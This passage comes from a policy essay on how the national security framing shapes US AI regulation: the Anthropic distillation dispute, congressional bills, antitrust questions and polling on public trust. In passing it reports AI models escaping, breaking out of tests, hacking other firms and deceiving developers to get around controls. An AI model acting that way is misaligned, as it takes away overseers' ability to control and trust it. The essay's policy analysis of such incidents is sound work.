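Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed that a person's yearly risk of death from nuclear power should be at most one in 10,000, with a design target of one in 100 million. If everyone in a country of 340 million faced those risks, the limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the target three or four. Starr thought experts should calculate such risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept.

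No public body has decided how much risk from AI is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and AI safety organisations have made that decision themselves, using competition with China to justify accepting more risk. They also object to how AI developers borrow engineering terms. A safety case, for example, is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, but they think AI developers use the term for much weaker claims. An army that relies on such claims could deploy a system that fails in battle or that an enemy can manipulate.

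The US nuclear record supports the fear that security pressure lowers safety standards. Until the mid-1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In the 1950s it told people living downwind of its Nevada bomb tests that they were in no danger, and in 1990 Congress created a programme to compensate those who later fell ill. This history also makes the Cold War a poor example of democratic decision-making about risk.

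The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic only partly fits their account. Here the company wanted stricter limits on military AI than the government did, and NSPM-11 later extended the government's position to every supplier. But the dispute does support their underlying complaint, because the Pentagon and Anthropic were deciding through a contract negotiation how much risk soldiers and civilians would face.

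### The argument that it strengthens them

Security agencies have laboratories, classified intelligence and legal powers, which voluntary company promises don't provide. They may also persuade politicians who distrust regulation. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models, while the White House was warning that heavy regulation could hurt competitiveness with China, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

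*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump's officials after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. They had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. By December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the administration was in effect requiring approval before AI models were released. The article also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

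Mythos, an American model, changed officials' minds because it was very good at hacking. This security concern is different from the one about distillation, and it is a reason to test American models as well as guard them.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) takes this reasoning furthest. It proposes that federal science, defence and health agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, much as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities, with required safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as Pentagon inspectors do in weapons factories. The proposal would give AI the public thresholds that Khlaaf and Myers West say it lacks.

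A security agency may, however, neglect harms outside its remit. The framework's hazard levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but they would not cover a chatbot that encourages a teenager to commit suicide.

Besides security officials, other groups asked for stricter rules. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter asking the Senate for mandatory standards (ARI, 2026). The signatory organisations mentioned national security but relied mainly on whistleblowers' accounts and the summer's incidents with AI agents. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

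### Three bills in Congress

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The table draws on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Who examines models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
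| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required before release | Yes |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He was arguing that safety rules are compatible with the AI race. He has not formally joined Trahan's revised version.

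The July bill used security language for an ordinary regulatory system. It would have created an under secretary for "AI Security", but the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* describes the bill as federal oversight of AI in interstate and foreign commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the official would make rules after public notice and comment. Companies would have to report stolen model weights, loss of control, and models that deceive their developers to get around controls. They do not seem to have to report distillation alone, because a distiller never accesses the weights.

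Schiff gave his reasons in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He wrote that developers were losing control of AI agents, that he had heard for years about an "existential threat to humankind", and that Congress had failed to regulate social media. He listed national security, along with the economy and everyday life, as something AI was disrupting.

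Rep. Sara Jacobs justified the SAFE AI Act by saying that no industry gets to police itself and that companies' models were breaking out of tests and hacking other firms. Her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) mentions national security once, in a list, and does not mention China.

The sponsors of the strictest proposals relied little on rivalry with China. Incidents may have mattered more than any security framing. In July, for example, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). But security did shape their remedy, since the bill would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action after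 consulting the director of national intelligence.

The SAFE draft has a similar emergency element. The commerce secretary could order a halt almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin. Until then, officials would have the emergency power without most of the rules that might make it unnecessary. The outline provides for due process and limits emergency orders to serious and immediate dangers, and these safeguards would matter a great deal in that period. If Congress passed it, the law would meet Salter's test of new executive powers more clearly than anything the distillation dispute has produced.

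### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Since 2023 Anthropic had promised not to train more dangerous models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. On 24 February 2026, a day after it published its distillation figures, it gave up that unilateral commitment. It instead promised regular public risk reports and said it would delay development if it was both leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

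Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will no longer be able to do useful safety research. It also said that its tests often gave unclear results, and that a single company could not put some safeguards in place alone. Protecting a model's weights from the best state hackers, for instance, would probably require help from national security agencies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind only itself while competitors raced ahead.

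Anthropic's closest competitors were OpenAI and Google, so this argument was not mainly about China. It resembles the reasoning Abiri criticises, with companies in place of countries. Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum on the same day, but his demand concerned military use, and nothing public suggests that it caused the change.

Anthropic can fairly say that the new policy is more honest, since a promise that a company expects to break means little. But the old promise would only have mattered once it became hard to keep. Anthropic's reasoning also implies that governments should bind every developer at once. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised the company in October over a leaked bill it had been circulating to lawmakers. He thought the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder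 to stop. If he is right, Anthropic dropped its promise because acting alone does not work, but then proposed weak rules for the industry as a whole.

### Can companies agree to slow down?

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to deliberately pace AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office describes a bill, written in response, that would direct CAISI to monitor how far AI systems can develop their successors by themselves.

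OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November. According to The Next Web, they proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

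Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreement would set a minimum perplexity.

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gains in hacking came mainly from such training, and a perplexity limit might not have caught them.

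The SAFE draft is more flexible because it would let CAISI limit either the growth of a model's capabilities or the inputs to its development, such as computing power.

### Does competition with China support restraint or oppose it?

Company leaders have used the security framing to argue both against a pause and for more careful development. In 2023 Senate testimony that Abiri quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that an American pause would only "hand over its power" to adversaries. In a January 2026 essay, he argued that denying China chips would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build AI more carefully. A lead improves safety in this way only if someone uses it for that, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause a month after the essay.

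The distillation accusations complicate the case against slowing down. If copying is the "critical core" of Chinese development, as the NSA, CISA and the FBI say, then Chinese progress should also slow when American companies stop releasing better models to copy. Anyone who accepts that claim has less reason to fear that China would overtake the United States during a pause. A pause is riskier if Chinese companies can advance without American models, but in that case stopping distillation will also achieve less. The evidence so far suggests that they depend partly on American models.

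### Antitrust and the right to cooperate

Any agreement among American companies to slow AI development could violate antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. The agreement may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

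Fear of antitrust law has also slowed the exchange of warnings about distillation. In July, Schiff and the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would exempt companies from that law when they share information about AI security risks in good faith. Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) presents the bill as a defence against Chinese theft, but the exemption would also let companies agree to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models if they gave written notice first.

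The second part is a safety measure that would apply to American models, and fear of China helped bring it before Congress. The supporters include the America First Policy Institute and Google as well as the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI. An agreement to hold back a finished model would fit the exemption. OpenAI's proposal seems to require a limit on training more capable models, which might not fit, because a company can use a model internally without deploying it to customers.

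The same legal leeway could help large companies exclude smaller ones. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research agreement on pollution controls to delay the equipment they were supposed to be developing. AI companies could likewise call a competitor's cheap model high-risk, or share a list of suspected distillers that wrongly includes an honest start-up, cutting it off from every major supplier at once. The Frontier Model Forum, which Schiff's office names as a possible coordinating body, acknowledges that the methods distillers use also have benign uses. The forum was founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all sell access to AI models.

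The bill limits the exemption to cooperation whose exclusive purpose is to reduce security risks, and lets the attorney general ask a court to stop abuses. These safeguards help, but officials have to notice an abuse before they can act on it. Companies can share account details and attack methods without discussing prices, customers' business or release dates, so a narrow exemption would cover most of what they need against distillers. Agreements to delay releases need closer supervision, because keeping a dangerous model off the market also protects the products the companies already sell.

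## What has the security framing done to public trust?

Rules and agreements on AI safety need support from people who have to take most warnings on trust. American voters have mostly heard about a race with China. AI experts heard accusations they could partly check, and foreign customers lost access to two models overnight. Evidence about one of these groups is weak evidence about the others.

No published survey or experiment appears to have measured how the public responds to the distillation accusations. Pollsters have asked Americans about China, safety rules and who should run AI, but not whether they believe Anthropic's account of the copying. General pessimism about AI doesn't show whether they do. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026) reports that people were more pessimistic this year than in earlier polls about what AI would do for them and for society, but they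 also had job losses and runaway agents to worry about.

### What would Americans give up for a lead?

Most Americans want their country to be ahead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 adults that spring. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more, and 37 percent rated it 10. Ratings of concern about a Chinese lead were almost identical.

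Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports less enthusiasm than RAND did. Of the 3,488 adults surveyed in late June, 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54 to 34 percent), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30. RAND and Pew used different scales, so the difference between their results doesn't mean that enthusiasm fell.

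Neither question measured what people would sacrifice, but a 2025 Gallup poll for SCSP did. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. The question did not mention China, and doing so might have changed some answers.

Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans favoured regulation on those terms than opposed it. The firm published no exact percentages, so the majority could be narrow. It had found a similar majority in March 2025, when it asked about American companies becoming less competitive. The accusations of February 2026 therefore don't seem to have turned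 voters against safety rules, though two differently worded polls could miss a modest change.

Calling a rule a national security measure may even cost it support. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters, whom the advocacy group questioned in June about several ways of checking AI models:

| Proposal | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
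| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Formal review before release | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| Federal national security testing | 59% | 56% | 65% |

The security version did worst, mainly because Democrats liked it less. The proposals also differ in ways other than their framing, and the group recruited its voters from online panels that anyone can join. Still, a sponsor who expects the word "security" to win public support should probably test that first, though the word may work better on officials.

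### Do threat messages change minds?

The closest test is a 2018 experiment described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Researchers told Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning, then gave some of them a short news article. One version quoted a National Security Council official on the need to stay ahead, another quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a catastrophic war, and a third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone.

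The official's call to stay ahead barely changed participants' views. Musk's warning led to a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. But all participants, including those who got no article, had already read in the introduction that an arms race was under way. The official's call may have had little effect because the introduction had already influenced their views.

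America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found a larger effect in an older survey. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33 percent, after people considered China becoming the world leader. The pollsters asked the same people twice, without a comparison group, and some may have changed their answer because they felt prompted to.

Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage or restrict a technology, varying who owned it and how sophisticated it was. Foreign ownership lowered support by about half a standard deviation, while sophistication made almost no difference. This was a pilot, and the ownership effect was no longer statistically significant in a second version of the analysis. People's behavior can also differ from their survey answers.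 RAND points out that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in America soon after its release.

### Whom do Americans trust to run AI?

Voters in the AI Policy Institute poll preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports whom respondents to the same RAND survey would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. "None of the above" was the most common single answer. Of those who picked an arrangement, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership, although the survey also found strong concern about China.

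People who worried more about a Chinese lead were more willing to trust the US government and private firms. For each extra point of concern on the ten-point scale, the odds of choosing the government rather than "none of the above" rose by about 14 percent, and the odds of choosing private firms by about 11 percent. Concern about China had no clear link to support for a multinational partnership. These are correlations, and people who already trust American institutions may be more likely to believe what they say about China. Still, the results count against the idea that fear of China automatically makes people distrust whoever warns them about it.

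Voters can worry about China and still support international rules on AI. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Trust in technology companies may also have little effect on support for regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries including the United States and China, found no significant link between trusting technology firms and wanting AI rules.

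### How did experts receive the accusations?

Lichtenberg found the reaction to Anthropic's February post "notably skeptical", both online and among people who follow the industry. Much of the early mockery was about Anthropic's own use of other people's work. Later objections were more specific. Lambert and Toner, for example, questioned how much copying explains, and other experts criticized the charge against Moonshot. It is hard to say how many AI researchers share these doubts, because nobody has polled them and journalists tend to quote people with strong opinions.

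Anthropic could remove some of the doubts about its accusations without publishing its customers' conversations. A lawsuit would let the accused companies demand the evidence, but it would be slow, and they might not appear in court. Anthropic had not announced one when Lichtenberg wrote. An independent auditor could work faster by examining a random sample of the 24,000 accounts under a confidentiality agreement. If the auditor checked 400 accounts and agreed with Anthropic about 90 percent of them, the rate for all 24,000 would probably be between 87 and 93 percent. The auditor would also need to see how Anthropic linked the accounts to particular companies, because Anthropic could identify a reseller correctly and still be wrong about its client.

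An auditor could separately test whether a company trained on Claude's answers, if the company's model is open-weight. Suppose Anthropic prepares 20 pairs of harmless stylistic oddities, such as two unusual names for a variable in a program. It tosses a coin to decide which of each pair to show to suspected distillers, never uses the other one, and gives the auditor the list. When the suspected company releases its next model, the auditor checks which oddity in each pair the model assigns a higher probability. A model that had never seen Claude's answers would have about a one-in-a-million chance of favoring the planted oddity in all 20 pairs. Such a result would show that Claude's text reached the training data, though the company might have bought it from someone else. A negative result would prove less, because the company might have filtered the oddities out.

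### "Not a safe AI company"

Experts made a different complaint about Anthropic in November. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on the 18th, a day before the company's shares began trading, and calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It objects that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

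The organiser was the Center for AI Safety, which also organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Dario Amodei signed. Its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), describes a "rare coalition". The signatories listed in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) include safety researchers, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Among them are the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, founder of the accelerationist movement. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

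Some signatories have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. These interests are no better a reason to dismiss the signatories than Anthropic's share price is to dismiss Anthropic.

The statement doesn't mention China or distillation, but competition is indirectly relevant because Anthropic defended dropping its promise to pause by citing its rivals. Nate Soares, a signatory who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacks that defence in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than others, but he argues that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary.

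Anthropic seems not to have published a reply to the statement. It defended itself more generally in September, when a researcher resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson told reporters that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology.

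Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, takes a position between the two. He credits the company with bold stands that required considerable sacrifice, and thinks it can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short. Heidy Khlaaf is harsher in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, saying that Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm its chatbot can do now.

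### What did customers abroad learn in June?

The June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave foreign customers a reason to doubt American suppliers, because those customers lost access overnight and selected American institutions got Mythos 5 back first.

Officials had given customers little reason to think the order was justified. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called the national security concerns behind it "undefined". Three days after the order, the Abu Dhabi newspaper *The National* published Combs's *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (2026). A day later, Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026) attributed the order to an old grudge of Trump's. The evidence for retaliation is weak, but the secrecy around the order left room for suspicion.

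A foreign company that wants to protect itself from another such order has no ideal choice. Other American suppliers are subject to the same law. A domestic model may be worse, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. PYMNTS found growing interest in open models, which nobody can withdraw, but that interest doesn't show that companies are moving working products to them.

It is not clear whether any allied government changed its plans because of the June order. Britain kept testing models with the United States afterwards. European efforts to depend less on American technology were already well under way. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off the court, which later decided to move to German open-source software. That September the Dutch firm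 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, a French AI company. The order gave supporters of such projects a new example to cite.

Surveys of foreign opinion don't isolate the order's effect either. Pew Research Center notes that people in many countries now view China more positively than the United States, but that could have many causes. *People around the world see a winner on AI* reports a poll that found people saw the United States falling behind China. It came out three days after the order, so the pollsters had almost certainly finished collecting responses before the order was issued.

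### Can warnings wear out?

A listener who knows that a speaker gains from raising the alarm will sensibly discount it. Suppose the listener starts with a probability *p* that a danger is real. The speaker warns with probability *h* when it is real and *f* when it is not. After hearing a warning, the listener should believe in the danger with probability

$$P=\frac{p\,h}{p\,h+(1-p)\,f}$$

If a listener thinks a danger has a 20 percent chance of being real, and a speaker warns of real dangers 90 percent of the time, the effect of a warning depends on how often the speaker raises false alarms. A careful speaker, who warns in 10 percent of cases where there is no danger, raises the listener's estimate to 69 percent. A speaker who does so in 60 percent of those cases raises it only to 27 percent. The second speaker needn't be lying, since people with something to gain from a claim are often easily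 persuaded of it themselves. Repeated warnings give listeners a chance to estimate the false alarm rate, and they may then apply that estimate to the same company's warnings about quite different dangers.

The public can misjudge whether a security warning was justified. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster may look like a false alarm afterwards, and secret evidence makes it harder to tell a successful warning from a mistaken one.

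People already discount some AI warnings in this way. In June Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself without human help and called for the option to slow down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) stressed that the company had filed to go public days earlier. Scientific American called the warning "politically fraught" because it came from a front-runner. Claims about China can be discounted in the same way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI sold data and AI services to the military. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that some people who promote the Chinese threat believe in it, while others may be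 deliberately exaggerating it.

Evidence from other fields suggests that false alarms can do damage. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. The aftermath of the Iraq war is a closer political parallel. Britain had joined the invasion over weapons that turned out not to exist. In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle and lost by 285 votes to 272. He acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin the following month. Many MPs had accepted that the attack took place and still opposed a strike, so Iraq may have damaged trust in military action more than belief in the threat.

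There is also evidence that the public has not generally stopped responding to warnings. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* found that messages about the threat from China, though not about AI, moved foreign policy views in both parties regardless of who delivered them. The experiment did not test messages from a company with a product to protect, which is the case that matters here. After years of warnings from AI companies, 84 percent of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute said that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should make sure someone deals with it.

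The best counterexample is Anthropic's April warning about Mythos, which changed the minds of Trump's officials even though the company had an interest in making its model sound powerful. Anthropic was giving up sales by holding the model back, and the government could test it. Outsiders have not been able to check the distillation accusations in the same way.
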